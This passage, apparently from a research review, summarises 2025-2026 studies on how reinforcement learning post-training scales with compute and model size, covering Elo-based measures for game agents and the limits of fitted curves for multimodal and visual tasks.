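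*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. It also notes that most of its runs covered only the early part of the curve, before any levelling off. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more efficiently from mathematics problems, but with diminishing returns. At the same compute, a 32-billion-parameter model initially did better than a 72-billion-parameter model because it could make more updates.

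Some tasks may need a different measure of progress. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on two video games. Average game scores were hard to extrapolate, so the team compared agents in pairs on the same game levels and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. Ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. In one game, ten times the compute added 241 points, enough to win about 80% of comparisons against the agent trained with less. In the other game, however, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, and the team argues against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

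### Is there a curve for multimodal training?

Some evidence suggests that multimodal models improve steadily with more reinforcement learning, but it doesn't amount to a tested scaling law for visual tasks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that a natively multimodal model's training pass rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps, and that its accuracy on held-out tasks also improved smoothly. Meta doesn't give the fitted constants or separate visual tasks from text, so other developers can't use the result to predict the return on visual training.

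*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) comes closer by adding a vision component to four language models and training them with the same recipe on mathematics problems shown as images. Before reinforcement learning, the smallest model (4 billion parameters) earned no reward and the largest (32 billion) earned 0.72. After 150 updates, the gap between the best and worst models shrank to 0.14, and the largest reached about 0.80. Reinforcement learning evidently made up for much of the difference in size. However, these rewards were measured on training tasks, and reading printed problems from images tests only a narrow range of visual ability.

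*What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) proposes a scaling law that predicts a vision-language model's performance from the language model's ability with text and the amount of multimodal training data, rather than from the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Sarch and colleagues plot scores against reinforcement learning FLOPs in six visual categories, with repeated runs, but don't use the plots to predict scores after longer training.

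*Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (2025) notes that visual reinforcement learning runs often stop after tens or hundreds of steps, which leaves the models' maximum performance unclear. It trained models on mazes for up to 1,000 steps to make sure they had stopped improving.

The usual curves, the sigmoid and the straight line, may also have the wrong shape for visual skills, because neither can rise and then fall as compute increases. In the longer Geometry3K runs, the model's ability to find a named point improved slightly at first, then fell below its starting level. A curve fitted to the first 100 steps would have predicted further improvement.
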